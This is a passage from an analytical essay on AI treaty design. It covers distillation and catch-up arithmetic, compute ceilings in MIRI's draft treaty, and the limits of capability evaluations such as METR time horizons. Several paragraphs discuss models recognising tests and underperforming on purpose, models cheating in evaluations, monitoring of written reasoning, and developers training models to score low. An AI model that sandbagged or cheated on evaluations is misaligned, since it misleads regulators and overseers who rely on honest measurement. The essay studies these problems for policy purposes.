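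Let G be the lag in months when the freeze begins, and h the share of the outsider's progress that comes from its own work. Before the freeze, the outsider gains one month of progress each month, h from its own work and 1 − h from copying. Suppose that afterwards its own work continues at the same rate, while the gain from copying shrinks in proportion to the gap that remains. The gap g then changes at the rate

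dg/dt = −[h + (1 − h) × g/G],

and it reaches zero after

T = G × ln(1/h) / (1 − h) months.

If the parties instead cut off all copying on the day of the freeze, the outsider has only its own work, and T = G/h. With G = 6:

| Share of progress from the outsider's own work | Draws level if it can keep copying | Draws level if copying stops at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 7 months | 8 months |
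| 50% | 8 months | 12 months |
| 25% | 11 months | 24 months |
| 10% | 15 months | 60 months |

These times are proportional to the lag, so they halve if the outsider starts three months behind. If the parties freeze their models but leave them open to copying, the outsider's dependence on them delays it surprisingly little. An outsider that owed three quarters of its progress to the parties would still catch up within a year. It would then pull ahead at only a quarter of its old speed, which might matter more to the parties than when it caught up.

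The calculation assumes that the outsider's own work continues at the same pace. That work could speed up if the government increased its funding, or if the outsider's researchers used the parties' frozen models as assistants.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the present lag matters less than what the lag would become if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second includes smuggled chips, espionage and practice environments bought from American suppliers, as well as distillation, which they consider especially important because it may be both influential and fixable.

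Nobody has a good estimate of h, though there is plenty of evidence that Chinese laboratories copy. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot, as well as MiniMax, used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. But a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them.

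In the autumn of 2026, American laboratories tightened their defences against distillation, and for more than two months Chinese companies released no flagship models. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that many people took the lull as proof that the Chinese laboratories had depended on copying. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro with the defences still in place, which 佘 presents as a counterexample. Moonshot had earlier credited K3's gains to its own design work, including a new optimiser and new attention mechanisms. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese laboratories merely distil. Still, Moonshot could have collected training data before the defences tightened, and a company that invents a better optimiser can also train on the answers of another company's model.

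Whether a treaty needs China at all depends on the value of h. *America First*, a commentary on proposals to slow AI development, points out a tension between the popular claims that the United States can't slow down because China would overtake it and that China keeps up by copying American models. If copying explains most of China's progress, a freeze by the United States alone might slow both countries without a treaty. The commentary presents this as speculation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, also expect an American slowdown to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

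They are probably right about the direction, but the table suggests that the effect is modest unless the United States also stops the copying. Anthropic wants policymakers to disrupt distillation now to widen the American lead. That would increase G, but the laboratories that survived would be the ones that had learned to manage without American models, so the rival would be more independent by the time of a later freeze.

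### Which remedies reach outsiders?

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based or who has joined an agreement, so Moonshot has to comply if it wants European customers. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, but the approach has less power over AI because a laboratory can use a dangerous model internally, or sell it elsewhere, without entering the EU market. A ban on an open-weight model also comes too late once people have downloaded it, and AISI points out that users can remove such a model's safeguards. A similar rule in the United States would hurt American companies that rely on Chinese weights, because the country lacks an equally good open-weight substitute.

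Chips are easier to withhold than software. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on Article III of the NPT. Its members would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states that regulated frontier training and met the safeguards of an international AI agency. A state that failed could regain access by complying, whereas export controls that simply deny chips to China offer no such incentive. Belfield argues that only a few members would be essential, because the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in chipmaking have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a state can't stockpile them for long.

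Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and the development of methods that need less compute. States without access might also resent it as a new division into haves and have-nots, like the NPT's. The proposal assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more compute, and Belfield says the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, which they have. Beijing's restrictions on imports of Nvidia's H200 weaken the case further, because a threat to withhold chips has little force against a government that is already turning them away. Renting chips abroad is another way around the agreement, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted by The Decoder a few months before the November rule on rentals, called it easy.

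Negotiators can also delay a treaty's entry into force until the states that matter have joined. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. An AI treaty could wait for states with a set share of advanced chips, or for every state whose best model was within a year of the frontier. No party would then have to freeze while a close rival carried on. But a demanding condition risks giving every holdout a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors, and it is still not in force because nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. A percentage is safer than a list because it does not let one small state block everyone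 and adjusts as capability spreads.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover every developer at the frontier and most of those close behind. Two governments could also amend it faster than a hundred could. Belfield doubted in 2024 that China would take part in an international agency, given its rivalry with the United States, its anger over chip controls and Western fears of espionage. IFP recommends that the two governments start smaller, by using their existing AI dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways to verify a later agreement.

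Such a pact could fail as the INF Treaty did if a third country caught up, which at current lags might take months rather than decades. The two governments would have to watch other countries' models and agree in advance how to respond if one came close. They would also have to control releases by their own companies, because if either let a laboratory publish a frontier model's weights, developers everywhere could start from the level at which the two had agreed to stop.

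## How do draft AI treaties try to keep a compute limit tied to capability?

The draft treaties that set a compute ceiling come from researchers and campaigners, not governments. Their ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes. The most detailed draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also includes provisions to keep its ceiling tied to capability as methods improve.

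### How far apart are the proposed limits?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which name a compute limit. MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), sets the lowest limit, at 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs. The other two, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti et al.) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre), set the highest limits.

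| Proposal | Bans training above | Bans computing speeds above | Requires a licence or monitoring from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | – | 10^22 FLOP, or clusters larger than 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |

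A computer running at 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations, so developers would probably run into the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* first. At Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s, the same total would take under four months.

A ban at 10^27 FLOP with licences from 10^25 makes sense if today's largest models are tolerable under supervision and the worst danger comes from somewhat larger ones. Most existing models would fall far below the ban. Scher and colleagues note that many models near the frontier in 2025 were trained with only slightly more than 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, used about 5 × 10^24.

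Al Ramiah and colleagues use compute for a different reason. They think tests for dangerous abilities can't reveal dangers that nobody has thought of, so they prefer a measure that doesn't depend on knowing what to look for. They mention 10^25 as a figure from regulatory proposals, where crossing it brings closer scrutiny. The survey, which shares an author with their paper, instead lists it as the threshold for a ban.

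Scher and colleagues argue for a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be fatal.

The gap between the highest and lowest bans equals several years of research progress. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today will have an equally capable successor that takes 10^24 in about six years and eight months.

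### What does the MIRI draft require?

MIRI is an American nonprofit whose researchers believe AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would halt progress towards such systems until researchers know how to control them, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

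The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first report its code, data and expected compute to an international technical body. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the data centre and approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

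The separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is mainly for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. A treaty can't realistically stop people from using those models, but it could forbid large modifications to them.

Evidence on reasoning training suggests that the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP is a rough compromise that would slow the improvement of existing models without stopping it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero would have exceeded the limit, because its training used about a fifth of V3's compute, or 7 × 10^23 FLOP. But the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 used only about a twentieth of the limit and still raised the model's scores by several points.

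Scher and colleagues would "prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system", but their draft limits compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that it was trying to build superintelligence. This presumption would apply to a company that repeated DeepSeek's 2024 training run.

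The draft also sets a limit on hardware. Anyone may keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so in a week 16 of them perform at most

16 × 10^15 × 604,800 ≈ 9.7 × 10^21 FLOP,

or just under the 10^22 at which monitoring begins. At half their peak speed, which is more realistic, they would take about two weeks. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days because they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed, and then halve it for inefficiency. Their figure of two years to reach 10^24 follows from the same assumptions. Both figures are correct, since the draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full one.

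### Why isn't a fixed ceiling enough?

Suppose a dangerous capability takes D FLOP when a treaty begins, and the treaty bans training above a lower number, L. If better methods halve the compute needed every h months, training below the ceiling becomes enough for the dangerous capability after

T = h × log₂(D/L) months.

The drafters can postpone that date by lowering L over time, restricting research so that h gets longer, or starting with L far below D. The table shows how much time a safety margin provides at an eight-month halving time, and if restrictions slowed research to a third of that pace.

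| Safety margin (D/L) | Time until the ceiling fails, h = 8 months | Time until the ceiling fails, h = 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years 3 months | 6 years 8 months |
| 100 | 4 years 5 months | 13 years 3 months |
| 1,000 | 6 years 8 months | 20 years |

Only a thousandfold margin combined with much slower research lasts for the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind. Their draft therefore includes both a margin and research restrictions, and it also lets officials adjust the limit.

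### Lowering the limit

Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty planned its first conference on new technology for about eight years after the treaty took effect.

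Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits against pressure to relax them. But it also lets either government block a reduction, and a government whose laboratories had just found a more efficient method would have a reason to do so. Drafters could instead keep an emergency reduction in force until both governments agree to undo it. The governments might refuse to sign a treaty that gave an official so much power, though they could still recall the official if both agreed.

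Officials would also need a way to choose the new limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel set it using broad tests of capability, with a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. If a certain score once took 10^24 FLOP and a new model achieves it with 4 × 10^23, the panel would lower the limit to match. The MIRI draft is similar. Its technical body would test models trained below the banned level of compute to learn what each amount of compute can now achieve.

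The main drawback of a falling limit is that it covers more people each year. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a lower limit is harder to enforce because more actors can break it. If a limit of 10^24 FLOP halved every eight months, after ten years it would fall to about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about nine hours. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. A falling limit can therefore sustain a halt for several years, but not for decades.

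### Restricting research

The MIRI draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts methods for spreading training across many sites and work on faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would label each restricted activity either "controlled", meaning governments monitor it, or "prohibited". Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

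Each party would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But they estimate that 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, about a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and millions more know the basics.

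One objection is that forbidding large gains in efficiency would seriously restrict scientific freedom, since researchers in every area of machine learning try to get better results with less computing. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without the restriction, better algorithms would keep advancing AI however strictly a treaty limited compute. They add that work on specific applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling would remain legal.

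That exemption may be hard to apply, because general methods often come out of work on specific problems. The transformer came out of work on machine translation, which officials would probably have classed as a harmless application. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

Governments have restricted research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Whether this "born secret" doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech is still unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. An American law against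 publishing algorithms would face the same question, and algorithms have many more peaceful uses than bomb designs.

A less encouraging precedent for the drafters is the American arms export rules, which restricted encryption technology until the government relaxed them in 1996. The 1975 Asilomar conference is a more attractive example. Biologists there voluntarily agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But AI companies would have to give up far more money than those biologists did, so a purely voluntary ban is less likely to hold. In the 1990s an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and a treaty could offer AI researchers something similar.

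Monitoring people also becomes less effective if AI systems do the research. The MIRI draft leaves existing models running, on the assumption that as of August 2025 they couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption has become harder to defend. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem and wrote that a treaty that came too late would have to control inference as well as training.

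Drafters could also restrict experiments without deciding which ideas to forbid. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting how much of a company's compute goes to research on new capabilities.

### Starting with a wide margin

A low ceiling is the simplest way to keep a compute limit tied to capability, because it requires no list of forbidden ideas and no annual negotiations. But it works only if the drafters have some idea how much compute a dangerous capability takes, and they don't. The MIRI limit has a tenfold margin if the capability takes 10^25 FLOP and a thousandfold margin if it takes 10^27.

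Scher and colleagues reply that this uncertainty favours a low limit, because governments can raise a limit that proves too strict but can't undo a catastrophe. This argument is persuasive if one accepts their view of the danger. Someone who thinks superintelligence is distant, or easier to control than they expect, will give more weight to the useful models the limit would block. The draft would allow some of these models by letting the technical body authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

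The margin has also been shrinking since the draft appeared in November 2025. The draft set its limit at 10^24 FLOP partly because that was slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. With the compute needed for a given capability halving every eight months, 10^24 FLOP now achieves about what 3 × 10^24 did then, so the gap between the limit and that model is nearly gone. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's capability score in January 2026 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate of progress, a model of that quality would fit under the MIRI limit by about autumn 2027. This may be acceptable, since GPT-5 did not cause human extinction, but a treaty signed in 2028 with the same number would be much weaker than the draft was meant to be.

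A wide margin also means that most violations would involve harmless models, and the MIRI draft allows severe responses. Governments would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans, but as a last resort they could sabotage a project or destroy its data centre. Other parties would have to accept such an attack without retaliating.

The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests shows how this could go wrong. The United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a numerical limit largely because of a faulty formula, but nobody had the right to bomb the test site. Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against weapons programmes, as Israel and the United States did against Iran in 2025, and that written rules would restrain that use. The draft requires a state to explain its attack and stop once the threat ends, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. Only the United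 States and China would sit on the council at first, so a review of an attack by either would need the attacker's consent.

Critics also worry that governments would use the treaty's powers over chips and researchers against their own citizens. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but think having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could then end up controlling a superintelligence. This comparison again depends on how likely superintelligence is, while the surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty took effect.

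### What are governments negotiating?

Official talks have not yet addressed compute limits. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Lifland and colleagues interpret "pacing" as controlling when developers may build AI above a specified capability level, which is closer to what the MIRI drafters would have preferred. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying America had to stay ahead of China (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

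Later that month Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a more modest dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue". The American name sounds more ambitious than it is, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

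Before the two leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Britain wants a broader agreement. It will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027, and Burnham hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

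- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain is prioritising this agreement over a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China to join.

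Neither the September announcements nor the British guardrails include a compute figure. The guardrails describe results that almost everyone wants, but they do not specify when they apply, so it is unclear which developers and models the compact would cover. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is the closest to an internationally agreed number, since it applies in 27 countries, but it triggers extra duties rather than a ban.

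The current talks fit the first stage of the MIRI plan, which starts with transparency and confidence-building and adds limits only later. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It will have to write them while admitting that current safety methods have "significant limitations", quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

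## Can an agreement be keyed to measured capability instead?

The MIRI drafters settled for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capability before training. Testers can measure capability afterwards, and some AI companies already tie their safety precautions to the results. These measurements show roughly how capable a model is and how fast the best models are improving. They are much less reliable for determining whether a particular model is above or below a threshold, which a treaty limit on capability would require.

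### How do testers measure capability?

The most direct way to measure capability is to test for the dangerous skill. To measure hacking ability, for example, testers set up simulated computer networks, give the model tools and a token limit, and count how often it breaks in. The result is easy to relate to a particular harm, but it covers only one skill, and someone still has to decide which score is dangerous.

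METR's time horizon rates tasks of many kinds by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

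p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, H is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half. A drafter who cared about reliable performance could use the shorter 80% horizon instead. With b = 0.86, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. These hours are human working time, and a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster.

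In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's November 20 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures mostly describe software work. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

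The Epoch Capabilities Index does without human timings. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, with the S-shaped curves that Ho and colleagues used in their benchmark study:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all the values together, using models that have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, so it can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. The record is 174, reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in Epoch's November 11 newsletter. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later.

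An index value means little until someone translates it back into test scores, and averaging hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Its closest rival, Claude Fable 5.1, scored lower overall but higher on software engineering, at 167. A treaty aimed at cyberattacks would need a more specific measure than the overall index.

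### Which side of the line is a model on?

Suppose a treaty forbids models that can succeed on at least 50% of hacking tasks of a certain kind. Inspectors try a model on 50 such tasks and it succeeds on 20, a score of 40%. With a different 50 tasks, the score would probably have been a little higher or lower. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.4 × 0.6/50) ≈ 0.069.

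A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 26% to 54%. The model's real success rate could be above the limit, and the test can't show whether the developer has broken the treaty.

Adding tasks narrows the interval slowly:

| Tasks | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 26% to 54% |
| 100 | 40 | 30% to just under 50% |
| 200 | 80 | 33% to 47% |
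| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% |

A model that scored 45% would need about 380 tasks for its 95% confidence interval to exclude 50%. Repeating the same tasks doesn't help much. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the mixed tasks, running each of 50 such tasks six times instead of once narrows the interval only from about ±14 percentage points to about ±12.

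The treaty would also have to settle who bears the burden of proof. If a model counted as over the limit unless the interval ruled that out, 19 successes in 50 would be enough to put it over. If inspectors had to prove a violation, they would need 32 successes in 50. The first rule risks accusing states that complied, and the second lets a state go well past the limit without consequences.

METR's time horizon estimates also have wide intervals. The table's first two rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the third comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

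| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

Under a ten-hour limit, METR could not have said with 95% confidence which side either Claude model was on.

These intervals leave out some errors in the method itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human timings and found that counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier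 for a developer than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A treaty that allowed "one more doubling" would allow different amounts of progress depending on where a model started.

### Where else do the measurements fall short?

A developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, so by the time inspectors find a violation, the model already exists as a file that someone could copy or steal. METR's evaluations also take at least one to two weeks after it gets access. Testing partly trained versions would give earlier warning, but only if the skill being tested develops gradually. Testing has its own risks, since the attack on Hugging Face began as a test of hacking ability.

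Results also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a skill, which researchers call elicitation. In January 2026 METR compared two sets of software for running the same tasks. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes with one and 78 with the other, and GPT-4o's was 9.2 and 6.0. The gap nearly disappeared on a larger set of tasks, so good testers can probably keep this error small, but a government whose model was close to a treaty limit would have little reason to draw out its full capability.

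Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once the best models pass nearly every task, their scores can't show which is stronger, and Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment and colleagues used harder tasks in November, but they say in their report's title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

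One reason is that long tasks are slow to calibrate. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January set that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

Replacing a worn-out test can also change the results for old models. When METR updated its tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. Under a three-hour limit, the update would have made GPT-5 illegal without any change to the model. Scores on Epoch's index can shift too. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall in Lee's comparison and 169 in the November newsletter, presumably because Epoch had added new results and recalculated the scale.

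The new tasks that call for judgment are harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. This finding helps show whether AI can take over research, but it rests on the opinions of METR employees, and American and Chinese officials could argue indefinitely about scores based on opinion.

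Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and might then hold back. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test material and records of real use, and asked which was which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily underperform on it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which would have made the model look stronger than it was. This check works only while a model's written reasoning stays readable and honest.

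Finally, developers can train towards a test. Any task that a program can mark can also serve as practice for reinforcement learning, as METR's author points out, so it is hard to write one that doesn't overstate what models can do in real work. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in scores was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can most easily train towards tests. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro are consistent with this. The model looked much weaker on tests that CAISI selected than on those DeepSeek had reported.

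Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test scores vastly overstate what models can do in real work. At 80% success, the time horizons projected from test scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they compare a projection with company data on quite different tasks. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also suggests that test scores overstate capability. Epoch gave six models some of its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

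Under a treaty, a developer near the limit would want a low score. Secret test questions help prevent developers from inflating their scores, but do little to stop them from lowering them, because a developer can train a model to fail at a whole subject without seeing the questions.

### How have companies' own thresholds worked?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks models by how much harm they could help cause and calls for stronger safeguards at higher levels. SB 53 makes large developers in California follow the frameworks they publish, so a company's own capability threshold can now have legal force.

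The first dispute over a capability threshold came within six weeks of California's AI safety law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI seemed not to have them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this one did not.

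OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on "proxy evaluations" and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, and that a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

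The company therefore wrote the criterion, interpreted it, chose the tests and announced the result. METR published an independent measurement of the model's time horizon on February 20, about two weeks after the model's release. Even that measurement would not have settled the argument, because the framework didn't specify how long a horizon had to be to count as long-range.

OpenAI's next case went better. Its framework has a "critical" level above "high". A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that early results for Astra, then unreleased, were too strong to rule out this level. Several weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path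 to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that the model had reached it.

OpenAI gave its own product its most alarming rating, though it could have avoided doing so by continuing to call the evidence inconclusive. It also treated uncertainty as a reason for caution. But the rating did not stop the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's launch two days later and described stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The critical level triggers safeguards that OpenAI designs for itself. A treaty that banned models at that level would have given the company a much stronger reason to find that Astra fell below it, and words such as "many" and "well-defended" would have left it room to do so.

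The July attack also shows how much damage is possible below the critical level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only "high", and that model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The rating may still have been correct, since a stronger unreleased model was also involved and the attack was on one company's systems rather than many. A treaty limit at the critical level would still have allowed GPT-5.6 Sol.

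### Why use capability triggers anyway?

A limit on capability doesn't become obsolete when methods improve. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with far less compute. The EU's compute threshold covers only GPT-5, but a limit of 145 on Epoch's index would have covered both. Testers also don't need to know whether a skill came from pre-training, distillation or a better set of tools.

The errors look less serious when expressed as time. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. The whole interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers about 13 months. This is a lot when regulators must decide whether one model is legal under a treaty, but drafters could allow for it by setting the limit lower. If they feared models with a horizon of 1,000 hours, they could set the limit at 100, which gives a margin of about a year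 at the present rate. Compute limits need a margin too, because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain.

The trend in capability is also much more certain than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though individual time horizons changed a great deal. A treaty could therefore use time horizons fairly safely to decide when the parties must meet, share information or begin stricter inspections, because a mistake of a few months would do little harm. A ban on a particular model, backed by sanctions or force, needs more precision than the tests provide.

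Finally, a law can allow its measure to be replaced later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers be able to change both the number that sets a threshold and the metric behind it. If the metric were a capability test, they would have to replace it, because such tests stay useful for one to three years.

### What could a joint testing body fix?

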